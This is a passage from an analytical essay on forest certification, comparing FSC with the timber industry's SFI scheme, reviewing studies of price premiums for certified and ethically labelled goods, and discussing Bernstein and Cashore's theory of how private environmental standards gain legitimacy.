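The association then rebuilt the scheme in stages. Kim and Carlton (2001), in *Timber Industry Goes to Battle Over Rival Seals for 'Green' Wood*, date the addition of outside audits to 1999, for members that wanted to call themselves certified. In 2000 the association set up a Sustainable Forestry Board of industry leaders, academics and environmentalists to take charge of the standard. In 2001 it announced a product label and a $25 million advertising campaign by the agency behind "Got Milk?". By then the two schemes looked more alike from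 the outside, but their rules for the forest still differed:

| | FSC | SFI in 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the rules | Economic, environmental and social chambers with equal votes | Board of industry, academic and environmental members |
| Outside audit | Required | Required only for certification and the label |
| Clear-cuts | Discouraged above 40 acres | Average of up to 120 acres |
| Herbicides and similar chemicals | Little or no use | No limit |

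SFI's backers replied that its members' clear-cuts averaged 60 acres, and that foresters used government-approved herbicides only once or twice in the life of a tree. Critics pointed to Pacific Lumber, a Californian company that stayed in the programme despite about 300 violations of state forestry rules between 1996 and 1999. The association answered that the company had enrolled but was not certified, and state officials confirmed that its violations had since fallen sharply.

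Most likely, competition from FSC began SFI's reform and retailers such as Home Depot sped it up. The association had started revising its code in 1998, before Blank's announcement, so he can't have started the process. In October 1999 the Certified Forest Products Council predicted that Home Depot's decision would push rival schemes to become more like FSC more quickly, and the new board followed in 2000. Trillium gave Home Depot and other buyers part of the credit for the tighter rules. A member of Conservation International, an environmental group that joined SFI's governing board, gave most of the credit to FSC's success.

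### Why suppliers preferred it

*Making the Brand* (Archambault 2006), a law-review study, concluded that Home Depot's policy had almost no effect on the number of American timber companies that sought FSC certification. But Fine Woodworking reported a "flurry" of certification among major Canadian companies. In 2002 about 12 million acres in North America were FSC-certified. SFI later claimed 150 million enrolled acres, including land that no outsider had audited. By 2003 outsiders had audited about 95 million acres of SFI land.

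For a large American timber company, SFI was the easier choice. The company already took part in SFI, because the trade association required it to, and needed only to add an audit. Choosing FSC meant following new rules and dealing with a new organisation, which the industry saw as run by its political opponents. Verschuren had named four big suppliers with whom Home Depot discussed its policy. Three of them, Weyerhaeuser, Georgia-Pacific and Louisiana-Pacific, soon appeared on a Society of Environmental Journalists list of companies that had passed outside audits under SFI.

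FSC certification was also a poor fit for American land ownership. Small private owners held 58% of the country's commercial forest and produced about half its timber, and most had less than 100 acres. Archambault cites estimates that certification cost less than ten cents an acre for a large estate and hundreds of dollars an acre for a small one. A mill that bought logs from hundreds of small owners would have had trouble getting enough FSC wood even if it wanted to.

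Collins Pine, an Oregon company, had been FSC-certified since 1993. By the late 1990s about half the wood from its two certified sites qualified for the label, but the company labelled only 5% because customers weren't asking for it. Archambault attributes FSC's failure in the United States to this lack of customer demand. She argues that campaigners should have tried to persuade shoppers, because the market was too fragmented for a retailer to force suppliers to change by itself. Home repairs and improvements took only 22% of American lumber, so a mill could sell elsewhere.

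Her point about fragmentation is more persuasive than her point about shoppers. B&Q's customers weren't asking for certified wood either, according to Alan Knight. Researchers who later tested labelled plywood in Home Depot stores found mixed results. The British chains had set a date for refusing uncertified wood, whereas American chains with half of the retail trade promised only to prefer certified wood and kept buying uncertified wood.

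In 2006 Sasser, Prakash and colleagues, in *Direct Targeting as an NGO Political Strategy*, used data on individual firms to study why campaigns aimed directly at American forest companies had not driven them into FSC. They concluded that the firms wanted to keep control over the rules that applied to them, and that their bad relations with environmental groups made an industry scheme more attractive. According to Greenspan's *Reaction Paper* (2005), a student's notes on an earlier draft, the study took account of government regulation, the cost of changing practices, market pressure and company culture. Greenspan also mentions the firms' fear that joining FSC would bring closer scrutiny.

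This would explain why the same tactics worked on Home Depot and failed on its suppliers. A retailer could satisfy protesters by changing some of what it bought, but a logging company had to change how it worked and give its critics a vote on the rules. However, campaigners presumably chose targets they were already on bad terms with, so some of those firms might have refused FSC even if nobody had picketed them.

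The retailers' side has been studied less. Auld (2012), in *Private Regulation In the Forest Sector*, observed that Home Depot and many of the companies that followed it had not met the letter of their commitments. To find out why, he examined American forest companies' certification choices over 20 years, considering activist pressure, government requirements and the firms' own structure and management. He wrote that 13 years after Blank's announcement there was still little careful research on whether such promises had changed practices in supply chains.

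### The cheapest label a buyer will accept

A sawmill's choice of certification depends on what its customers will refuse to buy. Suppose, using invented figures, that FSC certification would cost the mill $60,000 a year, including the cost of smaller clear-cuts, and SFI certification $20,000. If its main customer takes only FSC wood, as B&Q intended to, the mill compares $60,000 with the value of that customer's orders. If the customer accepts either label, the mill chooses SFI and saves $40,000 a year. If the customer prefers certified wood but keeps buying the rest, the mill may get neither. Home Depot's policy fell somewhere between the last two cases. It favoured FSC, and as late as 2004 it was resisting pressure from timber companies to extend the preference to SFI. But it had never defined "equivalent", and it could not do without uncertified wood.

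A general demand for "certified" goods therefore tends to spread the label that burdens producers least, in money, lost control and extra scrutiny, among those buyers will accept. Buyers' minimum requirements still matter, because a rival scheme has to meet them. Verschuren objected to schemes that audited themselves, and SFI brought in outside auditors. She did not press the issue of clear-cuts or herbicides, and SFI's rules on both stayed looser than FSC's.

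It is hard to say whether the forests did better or worse as a result. Without SFI, most of its 95 million audited acres would probably have had no certificate at all, rather than an FSC one. Bob Simpson, who ran a certification programme for private woodland owners, told Kim and Carlton that he couldn't understand why environmentalists did not see the industry's move as a victory. RAN called the SFI label a "hideous form of green washing" and wanted the industry to cancel it.

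Home Depot eventually stopped insisting on a single standard, as B&Q did. It now recognises several, including FSC, SFI, PEFC, the Canadian industry standard and the American Tree Farm System, which Simpson ran. In its *Sustainable Forestry Report*, Home Depot promises to give priority to suppliers that offer "third-party certified wood".

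## Shoppers, business customers and the price premium, 1997 to 2026

Archambault's advice to persuade shoppers rather than retailers assumes that shoppers will pay more for certified wood. If they will, a company that demands certification is only passing on its customers' demand, and their money can help pay for the audits and the better forestry. The price premium is the extra amount that buyers pay for a certified product over an otherwise identical one. Researchers have tried to measure it by asking people what they would pay and by watching what they buy, and the two methods give different results.

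### What people say they would pay

In *Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?*, Hiscox and Smyth cite two American surveys from 1999. In one, 76% of respondents said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment if it was certified as not made in a sweatshop. In the other, about 80% said they would pay more for goods made under good working conditions. But respondents did not have to pay the extra money, and they may have been embarrassed to say no.

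In a choice experiment, respondents choose between hypothetical products that differ in price, label and other features, and researchers infer from the choices how much a label is worth to them. *Valuing verified ecosystem services in FSC-ES forest certification* (Karunanithi, Tsuge and colleagues, 2026) reports a choice experiment with Japanese consumers on wooden desks from Indonesia. The label combined FSC certification with verified claims about carbon storage and biodiversity. The choices implied that respondents would pay 4.9% to 21.3% more for a labelled desk than for an uncertified one. However, when they ranked their reasons for buying, comfort, price and design came far ahead of the label.

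Academics ran the study, but FSC (2026) publicised it, in an article whose headline says Japanese shoppers are willing to pay more. The text below the headline describes these shoppers as a niche, mainly older women with higher incomes and people who work in the timber trade, and reports that only 33% of Japanese consumers recognise the FSC label. Respondents had little experience of buying certified goods. *Preferences for certified forest products in Japan* (Shoji, Nakao and colleagues, 2014) noted that Japanese consumers could buy almost nothing certified apart from paper, and *Price premiums for certified wood products in Japan* (Ota, Kamakura and Konoshima, 2022) still described certified products as uncommon.

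### Plywood and pencils

In the autumn of 2002, Roy Anderson and Eric Hansen of Oregon State University offered customers at two Home Depot stores in Oregon a choice between labelled and unlabelled plywood. At the same price, the labelled plywood outsold the unlabelled 2 to 1, according to FSC's *Ecolabel Study* (2003). When the labelled plywood cost 2% more, the unlabelled plywood outsold it 1.7 to 1, leaving it with 37% of sales.

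The two products were "virtually identical", whereas a certified product usually differs from its rivals in other ways too. If the labelled sheets had also been smoother or thicker, it would have been impossible to tell whether customers were paying for certification or for better plywood. Because similar sheets were sold in the same stores, the label and the price are the most likely explanations for any difference in sales. The test could not rule out that any label, whatever it said, would have attracted some buyers. It also measured the amount sold rather than the number of buyers, so a contractor who bought forty sheets counted as much as forty homeowners who bought one each.

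Michael Washburn, a vice president of FSC's American branch, said the result showed "that consumers actually care about environmental performance". But Anderson and Hansen warned in *Determining Consumer Preferences for Ecolabeled Forest Products* (2004) that their sample was too limited for the findings to apply to the general population. They also thought price matters most for a commodity like plywood, and that furniture buyers might behave differently.

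The label seems to have worked as a tie-breaker. Raising the price of the labelled plywood by 2%, or 40 cents on a $20 sheet, cut its share of sales from about 67% to 37%. If total sales did not change, a store charging the premium would have earned only about 0.7% more revenue from plywood.

Anderson, Laband and colleagues (2005), in *Price premiums in the mist*, sold identical wooden pencils with and without a label in two American university bookstores. They tried equal prices, a 20% premium for the label and, in one store, a 100% premium. Customers were largely indifferent to the label even when prices were equal, and as the premium grew, more of them bought the cheaper pencil.

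### Candles, towels and coffee

The most encouraging results come from ABC Carpet and Home, an expensive Manhattan shop with a reputation for supporting social causes. Between June and October 2005, Hiscox and Smyth put a "Fair and Square" sign about working conditions next to one brand of candles and one brand of towels, and left a rival brand of each unlabelled. They then raised the prices of the labelled goods in two steps. The table gives the labelled brand's share of the two brands' combined dollar sales.

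| Phase | Labelled candles | Labelled towels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the label | 52.9% | 28.7% |
| Label, same price | 54.0% | 30.3% |
| Label, price up 10% | 57.2% | 42.2% |
| Label, price up 20% | 61.2% | 46.2% |
| Label removed, old price | 51.5% | 30.7% |

The labelled goods took a larger share of sales when they cost more, partly because the shares are in dollars. A price rise increases a dollar share even if nobody changes what they buy. If customers had bought the same number of candles at the 20% higher price, the labelled share would have reached about 57.4%, which accounts for more than half of the gain. The same calculation explains little of the gain for towels, but that gain came while weekly sales were falling for both brands, from $609 to $481 for the labelled towels and from $1,516 to $559 for the others. After adjusting for seasons and longer trends, Hiscox and Smyth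 estimated that the label and the higher price together had raised sales of the labelled towels by about a third.

They acknowledged the test's limits. They could not raise the price of the unlabelled goods, so customers may have taken the higher price as a sign of quality. The two brands were different products, unlike the plywood, and the shop based its label on letters from the manufacturers, which no independent auditor checked. They also describe an earlier test by Kimeldorf and colleagues, who sold identical athletic socks in a Michigan department store. Only 43% of customers chose the socks labelled as made under good working conditions when the prices were equal, and about 25% did when the labelled socks cost more.

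Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, ran a stronger test in 26 stores of an American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. On the bins of the two best-selling Fair Trade coffees, they put either a Fair Trade label or a placebo, a label of the same size and colour that only named the coffee's brand. Each store had one label for four weeks and then the other, in random order. Sales of the two coffees were almost 10% higher with the Fair Trade label, and this time the mere presence of a label could not explain the difference.

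In a second experiment, every store displayed a Fair Trade label, and half of them at a time charged $1 more per pound. When the price of the more expensive coffee rose from $11.99 to $12.99, its sales stayed about the same, although the margin of error includes a fall of about 13%. When the cheaper coffee rose from $10.99 to $11.99, its sales fell 30%. In a 2006 survey that Hainmueller and colleagues cite, more than half of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least a dollar more per pound.

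Willingness to pay therefore exists, but it depends on the customer and the product. Demand for the two coffees reacted in opposite ways, although they sat in neighbouring bins with the same label. The experiments also give retailers little reason to want the label for its own sake. Total sales of loose coffee rose by only 1.6% when the label was displayed, too little to distinguish from chance, and the labels in the Manhattan shop had no clear effect on its total sales of candles or towels. Much of the labelled brand's gain probably came from sales of the brand next to it.

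The shops had some influence over the study designs. The grocery chain and the researchers agreed on the $1 increase to keep the coffee within its normal price range, and the Manhattan shop allowed increases of up to 20%. Both papers thank the shop's staff and name no funder in their acknowledgements. The certifier Fair Trade USA, which stood to benefit from the coffee result, publicised it in 2011 as confirmation that a prominent label increases sales.

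Shoppers' willingness to pay can't have been the main reason B&Q and Home Depot made their demands on suppliers, because shoppers knew so little about certification at the time. Archambault cites a survey in which 78.7% of undergraduates had never heard of forest certification. O'Brien and Teisl (2004), in *Eco-information and its effect on consumer values for environmentally certified forest products*, found that people were willing to pay for certified wood, but that the simple seals in use might prevent sellers from collecting a premium. Labels that told people more might well help.

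### What business customers would pay

For *Forest Products Certification*, Vlosky and Ozanne (1997) sent questionnaires to 500 architects, 500 building contractors and the 500 largest home-centre retailers in the United States, asking how much more they would pay for certified versions of three products.

| Group | Replies | Would pay nothing extra | Example of the average premium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
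| Architects | 102 | 31% | 16.4% for hardwood flooring |
| Building contractors | 73 | 42% | 12.3% for hardwood flooring |
| Home-centre retailers | 121 | 75% | 4.4% for a $1,000 dining set |

These answers also record only what companies said, and with a response rate of 20% they may over-represent companies interested in the subject. An unnamed corporate sponsor arranged the questionnaire's trial run. The order of the groups still makes sense, because an architect who specifies certified flooring usually spends the client's money, while a retailer buys huge volumes with its own. Retailers were also the most convinced that their customers would not pay more. Only 13% of them would help pay for chain-of-custody audits, and Vlosky and Ozanne expected suppliers to end up paying for them.

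The retailers did not much like the idea of certification either. They tended to disagree that American forests needed it, and they trusted the timber industry far more than environmental groups as a possible certifier. Respondents from companies with an environmental commitment mostly attributed that commitment to their top management, and gave little weight to bad publicity or pressure from campaigners.

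Vlosky and Ozanne submitted their paper in May 1996, more than two years before the protests at Home Depot. By the end of 2000, most of the largest American chains had declared a preference for certified wood. The campaign in between is a more likely explanation than a sudden change of heart among shoppers or retailers. Companies may also be reluctant to tell a researcher that protesters influence them, as Home Depot was in 1999.

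### Whether the money reaches forest owners

Fair Trade's rules include a payment to farmers, which for coffee was 20 cents a pound above the market price when the experiments were published, or about 2% of what the grocery chain charged. When the shop raised its price by a dollar, farmers still received 20 cents. Fair Trade's umbrella organisation estimated that communities received about $103 million in premiums in 2012, compared with global retail sales of over $6.6 billion the year before. That is less than two cents per dollar of sales, although farmers also benefit from a guaranteed minimum price when the market is low.

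FSC's rules do not set any payment to the forest owner. An owner gets a premium only if the sawmill agrees to pay one, and the mill will want to recover it from the next buyer. In Britain, Garforth and Thornber found that owners got no premium, although uncertified wood often sold for less. *Estimating demand for certification of forest ecosystem services* (Jaung, Putzel and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 188 FSC certificate holders about a possible extra certificate for benefits such as carbon storage. The holders preferred a version that would bring a 50% price premium, but showed little willingness to pay for the certificate. The survey did not measure the premiums they actually received.

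The amounts are small by the time a product reaches the shop, as B&Q's 10p a door showed, and some of the Oregon plywood buyers paid a much larger percentage. But the shopper's money would have to pass through the retailer, the door maker and the mill, and each could keep part of it.

### Why companies ask without a premium

A retailer that earns nothing extra from certified wood may still want it, because a campaign threatens its other sales too. If a chain has sales of £100 million, including £10 million of wood, and protests drive away 1% of its customers, it loses as much as it would from a 10% fall in wood sales. The retailer has to worry about shoppers staying away even if none of them would pay 2% more for plywood. Alan Knight's explanation of B&Q's policy as "management risk" fits this better than any of the studies of premiums do.

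Through certification, a retailer can also learn where its wood comes from, which most of B&Q's suppliers had been unable to say. Because the supplier hires the auditor, demanding certification costs the buyer little. Hainmueller and colleagues note that Starbucks and other big American coffee retailers typically charged the same for Fair Trade coffee as for comparable coffee. They presume that the companies absorbed the extra cost, which is tiny next to shipping, packaging and marketing. Timber retailers can often leave the cost with the supplier, especially one with few other large customers.

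Companies further up the supply chain may ask for certification because their own contracts require it. Builders, for example, may have promised a LEED rating or won a public tender for certified timber. Architects matter because they write the specifications. Archambault quotes Cashore and his colleagues as saying that a private scheme needs only "some demand along the supply chain", which need not come from shoppers.

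### What suppliers gain and lose

A label can change a supplier's behaviour even if nobody pays extra for it. Suppose two mills share a store's weekly sales of 100 sheets of plywood, and customers behave as they did in Oregon. A sheet sells for $10 and earns a mill $1 in profit, and certification costs 20 cents a sheet. The table shows one mill's weekly profit if it certifies its plywood without raising the price.

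| | Rival is uncertified | Rival is certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mill is uncertified | $50 | $33 |
| Mill is certified | $53 | $40 |

The mill earns more with a certificate whatever its rival does. But if both mills get one, each sells 50 sheets again and earns $40 instead of $50. Neither will want to give up its certificate, because it would then earn $33. If a mill passed the 20-cent cost on to buyers while its rival stayed uncertified, it would sell 37 sheets and earn $37. In this example, certification spreads because it wins sales from competitors, and the gain disappears once everyone has it.

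The result depends on the Oregon customers' preference for the label. If they were as indifferent as the pencil buyers, the mill would sell 50 sheets with or without it, and certification would cut its profit from $50 to $40, so the mill would have no financial reason to certify. If the store then refused uncertified plywood, the mill would earn $40 with a certificate and nothing without one, even though shoppers were still indifferent.

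The cost of the certificate matters too. If a small mill had to spend 70 cents a sheet on certification, it would keep only $15 of its $50, or 30 cents a sheet. It would earn more by selling its plywood to another buyer at a profit of 40 cents a sheet.

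## Cashore's theory of how private rules gain authority, 2002 to 2009

A mill that buys a certificate only to keep one customer will drop it when the customer stops asking for it. A private standard that depends on such calculations has little authority. In *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002), the political scientist Benjamin Cashore asked whether such a standard could gain authority, so that companies would follow its rules much as they follow a law, even though no state enforces them. His main case was forest certification, and he and several colleagues worked on the question for the rest of the decade.

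### Why anyone would obey

Governments can punish people who break their rules, but they also rely on most people accepting their right to make rules. A certification scheme's harshest penalty is withdrawing a certificate, so it needs that acceptance, or legitimacy, even more. Cashore borrowed the distinction between pragmatic, moral and cognitive legitimacy from organisational sociology.

Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest. If the owner of a Scottish conifer plantation gets a certificate because few British paper mills would otherwise take the wood, the owner grants the scheme this kind of legitimacy, and can withdraw it when the mills start accepting uncertified wood.

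An organisation has moral legitimacy when people judge that it is doing the right thing. Many of FSC's earliest supporters were small private forest owners who were willing to put environmental values before profit. They might keep a certificate even in years when it lost them money, but they would have reason to leave if they decided FSC was approving bad forestry.

An organisation has cognitive legitimacy when people accept it out of habit and no longer evaluate it, because doing without it has become hard to imagine. An example would be a timber buyer who asks for a certificate number as automatically as for a plank's dimensions, and couldn't say why the company started asking.

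Cashore later wrote the fullest version of the theory with Steven Bernstein, a political scientist at the University of Toronto. *Can non-state global governance be legitimate?* (Bernstein and Cashore, 2007) drew on more than 230 interviews and 21 country studies, mostly about forests. Its subject was political legitimacy, "the acceptance of shared rule by a community as appropriate and justified". Self-interest and habit almost always play some part in that acceptance, but neither is enough to explain it.

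One sign of it is that members stay when a decision goes against them. A logging company that loses a vote on herbicides and thinks the result is wrong, but stays in the scheme, is treating the scheme as an authority. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that if members reconsider their support with every decision, there is no governance in any meaningful sense.

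### Five features

Cashore's term for schemes like FSC, non-state market-driven governance, covers only those with five features:

| Feature | How FSC fits |
| --- | --- |
| No state uses its sovereign power to require companies to comply | Governments cannot join, and no law gives FSC its authority |
| Many interests can take part in changing the rules over time | Economic, social and environmental members have equal votes |
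| Authority comes from choices along the supply chain | Retailers, mills and forest owners decide whether to require or obtain certificates |
| The rules address social or environmental problems that companies have little incentive to solve | Standards for logging |
| Someone verifies compliance, and failure has consequences | Outside auditors, who can refuse a certificate |

The definition excludes accounting standards, because companies profit from having them, so no theory is needed to explain why they comply. It also excludes Nordic Swan, a Scandinavian ecolabel, which generally sets a fixed environmental measure for a product and has no comparable arena where companies and their critics can argue over the rules. The UN Global Compact, a set of principles that companies sign, doesn't qualify because it lacks the compulsory checks.

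Bernstein and Cashore's examples of schemes that do fit, or were moving that way, include Fair Trade, the Marine Stewardship Council for fish and several programmes that monitor factories for sweatshop conditions. They calculated that the sectors in which such schemes operated accounted for a fifth of the products traded worldwide, though certified products made up a much smaller share.

### Consequences and appropriateness

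To explain how a scheme gains authority, Bernstein and Cashore use two accounts of decision-making from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. Under a "logic of consequences", people choose the option they expect to benefit them most. Under a "logic of appropriateness", they ask what someone in their position ought to do.

Suppose a forest manager is deciding whether to spray herbicide beside a stream. Under the first logic, the manager compares the price of clearing the brush by hand with the risk of failing an audit and losing a customer. Under the second, the manager doesn't spray because responsible foresters don't spray beside streams. The manager may make the same choice under both, but will stick to it longer under the second if auditors stop coming or the customer goes elsewhere.

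Bernstein and Cashore thought that both logics are always present and that appropriateness becomes more important as a scheme matures. They described two ways this could happen. A scheme can change what is profitable, for instance by opening a niche market, so that even a purely calculating company behaves differently. Or a company can begin to see itself as a responsible business and follow the scheme's rules even when it disagrees with some of them. Only the second way changes the company's motives.

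### Who joins, and when

Their model has three phases:

| Phase | Companies that join | Main reason | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initiation | Those already at or near the standard | The certificate costs them little and sets them apart | A small niche market and little change in the forest |
| Building support | Some that refused at first | Campaigns and customers make staying out expensive, and certification starts to seem normal | Rival schemes that drift apart, converge or alternate between the two |
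| Political legitimacy | Virtually all | They accept the scheme as the place to settle disputes | Rules that can become stricter without putting members at a disadvantage |

During initiation there is little or no demand for certified goods, so a company needs some other reason to join. Managers may hope that a certificate will reduce risks, improve relations with local communities or prepare the company for future regulation. Privately owned companies with little debt can wait longer for these benefits. Environmental groups join because the scheme promises to deal with a problem they care about. The members form a small community and come to trust one another, but forest management changes little because the first companies to join were already managing their forests well.

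The early history of FSC broadly fits the theory. Most industrial forest companies refused to support it at first, and one of the few to join was Collins Pine in Oregon, which wanted to distinguish itself from heavily criticised competitors. But its customers weren't asking for the label, so the commercial benefit must have been small, and the owners' values or long-term plans probably mattered more. Bernstein and Cashore allow for this, since they expect a company to fall back on its existing values when it can't tell which choice is more profitable.

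The timing of boycotts is less clear. In the 2007 model, the first members join during initiation as volunteers who hardly need to change, and campaigners try to shame companies into joining only after that phase. According to a footnote, campaigners may target some firms while a scheme is starting up, but the model leaves this to the next phase for analytical reasons. *Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development* (Levin, Cashore and Koppell, 2009) summarised the same model but listed shamed and boycotted companies among the first to join.

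The forest cases give the 2009 version some support. British campaigners were picketing B&Q two years before FSC existed. B&Q was a retailer and did not have to change any logging of its own, but JD Irving, a family-owned forest company based in New Brunswick, also had critics, in both Canada and the United States, when it became one of the first North American forest companies to support FSC. Lawson and Cashore (2003), in *Company Choices on Sustainable Forestry Forest Certification*, proposed that companies under attack are more likely than their competitors to adopt a new environmental scheme early. They also thought that Irving wanted to stand out as a leader and had started before market pressure was heavy, so the case fits both versions.

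### The dilemma of the second phase

To grow, a scheme has to attract companies that are further from its standard and would pay more to meet it. Unless customers reward those companies for joining, the scheme must relax its rules to bring them in. Environmental groups oppose relaxing the rules, and some want them to be stricter, because the first members have shown that the existing rules are achievable.

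The table illustrates the conflict with invented figures for five forest companies, A to E, that sell the same amount of wood. A is already close to the standard and E is furthest from it. The figures are what each company would pay, per cubic metre sold, to meet a loose, a current and a strict version of the standard.

| Company | Loose | Current | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | €1 | €2 | €4 |
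| B | €2 | €5 | €7 |
| C | €5 | €7 | €12 |
| D | €9 | €12 | €17 |
| E | €14 | €18 | €24 |

Suppose that some buyers, who account for 40% of every company's sales, then announce that they will refuse uncertified wood. A company without a certificate can still sell that wood to someone else, but for €20 less per cubic metre. Spread over all its sales, the loss is €8 per cubic metre. Each company joins if the benefit exceeds its cost:

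| Benefit of joining, per cubic metre | Loose | Current | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Premium of €3 | A and B | A | Nobody |
| Avoiding a loss of €8 | A, B and C | A, B and C | A and B |

With a small premium, the scheme has one member under the current standard. It would lose that member by tightening the standard and gain a second by loosening it. With the threat of lost customers, the scheme has three members under the current standard and would gain none by loosening it. D would join the loose version only if losing customers cost it more than €9.

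If cost is a rough guide to how much a company has to improve its forestry, the threat also changes which standard brings the most improvement. Under the €3 premium, members spend a total of €3 on the loose standard, €2 on the current one and nothing on the strict one. Under the threat, they spend €8, €14 and €11. Campaigners who insist on a strict standard before there is demand for it may therefore get less improvement than a loose one would have brought. Once buyers apply pressure, loosening the current standard would cut the improvement by more than 40%.

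Even if the demanding buyers' share rose from 40% to 50%, the loss would be €10, and D and E would still refuse the current standard. Bernstein and Cashore similarly argued that if a market were divided in half, the uncertified half would be large enough to tempt members to cheat or leave. Some existing members may not want the scheme to grow either. A profits from being one of the few certified sellers, so it may prefer a small scheme unless its costs are so high that it wants competitors to bear them too.

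In response to this dilemma, campaigners commonly try to make staying out less attractive, often by pressing an industry's customers. Clothing companies, for instance, responded to a campaign about "dirty gold" much more readily than the mining companies that supplied the industry. Companies that dislike the standard commonly say first that existing law is adequate and, if that fails, set up a scheme of their own, as the American timber industry did with SFI.

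### How rivals might come together

In several sectors, Bernstein and Cashore also saw schemes move closer together. If companies and campaigners had acted only on calculation, they would have expected the schemes to keep moving apart. The chemical industry added outside checks to its own programme, Responsible Care, in 2005. The Fair Labor Association, which monitors clothing factories, introduced compulsory outside audits after a rival, the Workers Rights Consortium, appeared. SFI gave control over its rules to a board with members from outside the industry. Bernstein and Cashore argued that companies copy the most respected scheme in their field to gain credibility, which strengthens the idea that a proper scheme looks like that one.

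Arguments between the two sides can also change what each believes. Most leading environmental groups at first opposed certifying plantations or any logging in old-growth forest. Long discussions persuaded some activists that fast-growing plantations could take pressure off other forests, and FSC came to accept careful logging in some old growth. Those discussions also produced the concept of "high conservation value" forests, which foresters outside FSC now use too. An international group of timber companies publicly adopted nearly all of FSC's principles, although environmental groups were still not satisfied.

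Such contact can also go badly, as it did for Irving. Its lands in New Brunswick and Maine have similar forests and had suffered the same insect outbreaks, and it obtained certificates in both places, in 1998 and 2000. It then withdrew its support for FSC in Canada's Maritime provinces but continued to support it in the northeastern United States. Lawson and Cashore traced the difference to earlier political conflicts. In the Maritimes, opponents of pesticide spraying believed that governments had ignored them for decades. Some of them joined the regional talks on FSC's rules, and Irving felt excluded from them. In the American Northeast, landowners and environmental groups were used to negotiating, and a land company certified in 1993 was a moderating influence.

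Irving was the same company in both regions, so its ownership and culture can't explain the difference. But the case doesn't separate the effect of fairness from the effect of compliance costs. The two regions ended up with very different rules, and Irving was unwilling to give up clear-cutting or pesticides. It might have left the Maritimes scheme over the rules even if everyone had treated it fairly.

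Cashore also looked for a way round the dilemma. In a set of slides, *Sustainable Businesses in the Global Era*, he observed that early certification had changed very little on the ground in Sweden, South Africa and Canada's northern forests. He proposed tracking wood to shut out illegal timber as well as to reward the best companies. Most companies in industrialised countries would gain from that, because illegal wood pushes prices down. A study by the American timber industry estimated that world lumber prices would be 15% higher without illegal wood. In the example above, companies A to D might all support a rule against illegal logging while disagreeing about everything stricter. Such a rule is less demanding for forest owners than FSC's standards, and governments would have to define what is illegal.

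### What full authority would require

In the last phase, companies, campaigners and other interested groups still disagree, but they argue within the scheme and no longer about whether to belong to it. Because almost every legitimate company is a member, the scheme can raise its standard without its members losing business to outsiders. In the numerical example, no buyer would take uncertified wood at any price, so even E would have to meet the strict version of the standard or shut down.

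Bernstein and Cashore said that no scheme had got this far, so they could give no real examples. Their ideas about how one might came from research into how political opponents learn to work together. The opponents need to trust one another and have places to exchange and challenge expert evidence. Weaker participants, such as small producers and groups from poorer countries, must have a reasonable chance of influencing the outcome. A company in Irving's position would presumably also have to believe it had such a chance.

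They also noticed a circular problem. People argue in good faith mostly where they already accept the institution, but the institution needs such argument to win acceptance. They answered that learning has to come first, and that good formal procedures will only work well later. The theory has the least evidence for its account of how a scheme keeps its members during the learning.

### Possible futures

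Reaching full authority was only one possibility. Levin and colleagues listed five futures that earlier research had identified:

- A scheme gains full political legitimacy.
- It stays strong but confined to a niche or small market.
- It becomes established as a weak system.
- It merges with public authority in a hybrid.
- Governments take over and regulate the problem themselves.

In 2007 Bernstein and Cashore thought a government takeover was unlikely at the global level, because the obstacles that had prevented a forest treaty remained.

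Levin and colleagues added a sixth possibility, in which a private scheme repairs the weaknesses of a public agreement. Their example was the Gold Standard, a certificate for carbon projects. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, rich countries could meet part of their targets by paying for emission cuts in poorer ones. The projects were also meant to help those poorer countries develop sustainably, but the treaty did not define sustainable development, and critics complained that large dams and single-crop plantations could earn credits. Renegotiating the treaty could have undone what governments had already agreed. The Gold Standard instead certified projects that qualified under the treaty and met further environmental and social requirements.

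A scheme of this type doesn't have to persuade a whole industry to accept its authority, because the treaty has already created the market, so it can be useful with far fewer members than FSC would need. But demand for the certificate would vanish if governments abandoned the carbon credits.

### Forests since 2007

Cashore and his colleagues had expected results to differ from place to place. *Forest certification (eco-labeling) programs and their policy-making authority* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2003) compared eight regions of North America and Europe. *Governing through markets* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2004) followed FSC's competition with industry and landowner schemes in British Columbia, the United States, Germany, Britain and Sweden, and described it as a competition for legitimacy. In most of the world, no scheme has won.

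The survival of rival schemes doesn't by itself contradict the theory, because Bernstein and Cashore allowed that full authority might take the form of a network or a common set of minimum rules. B&Q and Home Depot now accept certificates from more than one scheme, but no single body has authority over FSC and its rivals. Some owners hold both FSC and PEFC certificates, probably to satisfy two sets of customers, which is a decision based on consequences.

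Other evidence points to the second phase. The German state of Hesse withdrew its state forest from FSC but kept its PEFC certification, so at least one large owner was still deciding which scheme to belong to. Most of the world's forest is uncertified. *Challenges to Legitimacy at the Forest Stewardship Council* (Schepers and Forni, 2010) lists rival schemes, the cost of certificates, plantations, illegal logging and access to markets as challenges. Most of these problems were already visible when Bernstein and Cashore wrote.

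British pulp and paper probably came closest to the last phase, since few mills would take uncertified wood by 2002. But British hardwood owners could still sell to local sawmills without a certificate. Of the listed futures, a strong niche best describes forest certification worldwide.

### Do norms explain anything that self-interest does not?

Sceptics who see companies as profit-seekers had argued that certification schemes could never be effective, because a standard strict enough to matter would put its members at a disadvantage. Bernstein and Cashore replied that this underestimates the schemes because it assumes that participants' interests are fixed. They thought that campaigners who learned to accept plantations, and companies that came to describe certification as ordinary good practice, had partly changed what they wanted.

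The companies' statements are weak evidence, because a company has an incentive to describe a commercial concession as a principle. SFI's reforms also have a simpler explanation: timber companies wanted to keep selling to retailers that objected to self-auditing. Bernstein and Cashore acknowledged that the two kinds of motive become hard to separate in the second phase. They also reported that companies required only to prefer certified goods were much more likely to support a scheme than companies that had to change their own operations, which is what a theory of pure self-interest would predict.

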